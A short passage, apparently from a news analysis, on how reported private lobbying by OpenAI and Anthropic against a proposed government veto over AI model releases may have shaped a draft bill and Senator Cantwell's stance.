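Private lobbying could still have affected the terms. In June, OpenAI had opposed a government veto over releases, and Punchbowl News's unnamed sources said Anthropic objected too, so apparently neither company backed the draft's strongest provision. Weakening it to satisfy the companies would have made Cantwell even harder to win over.
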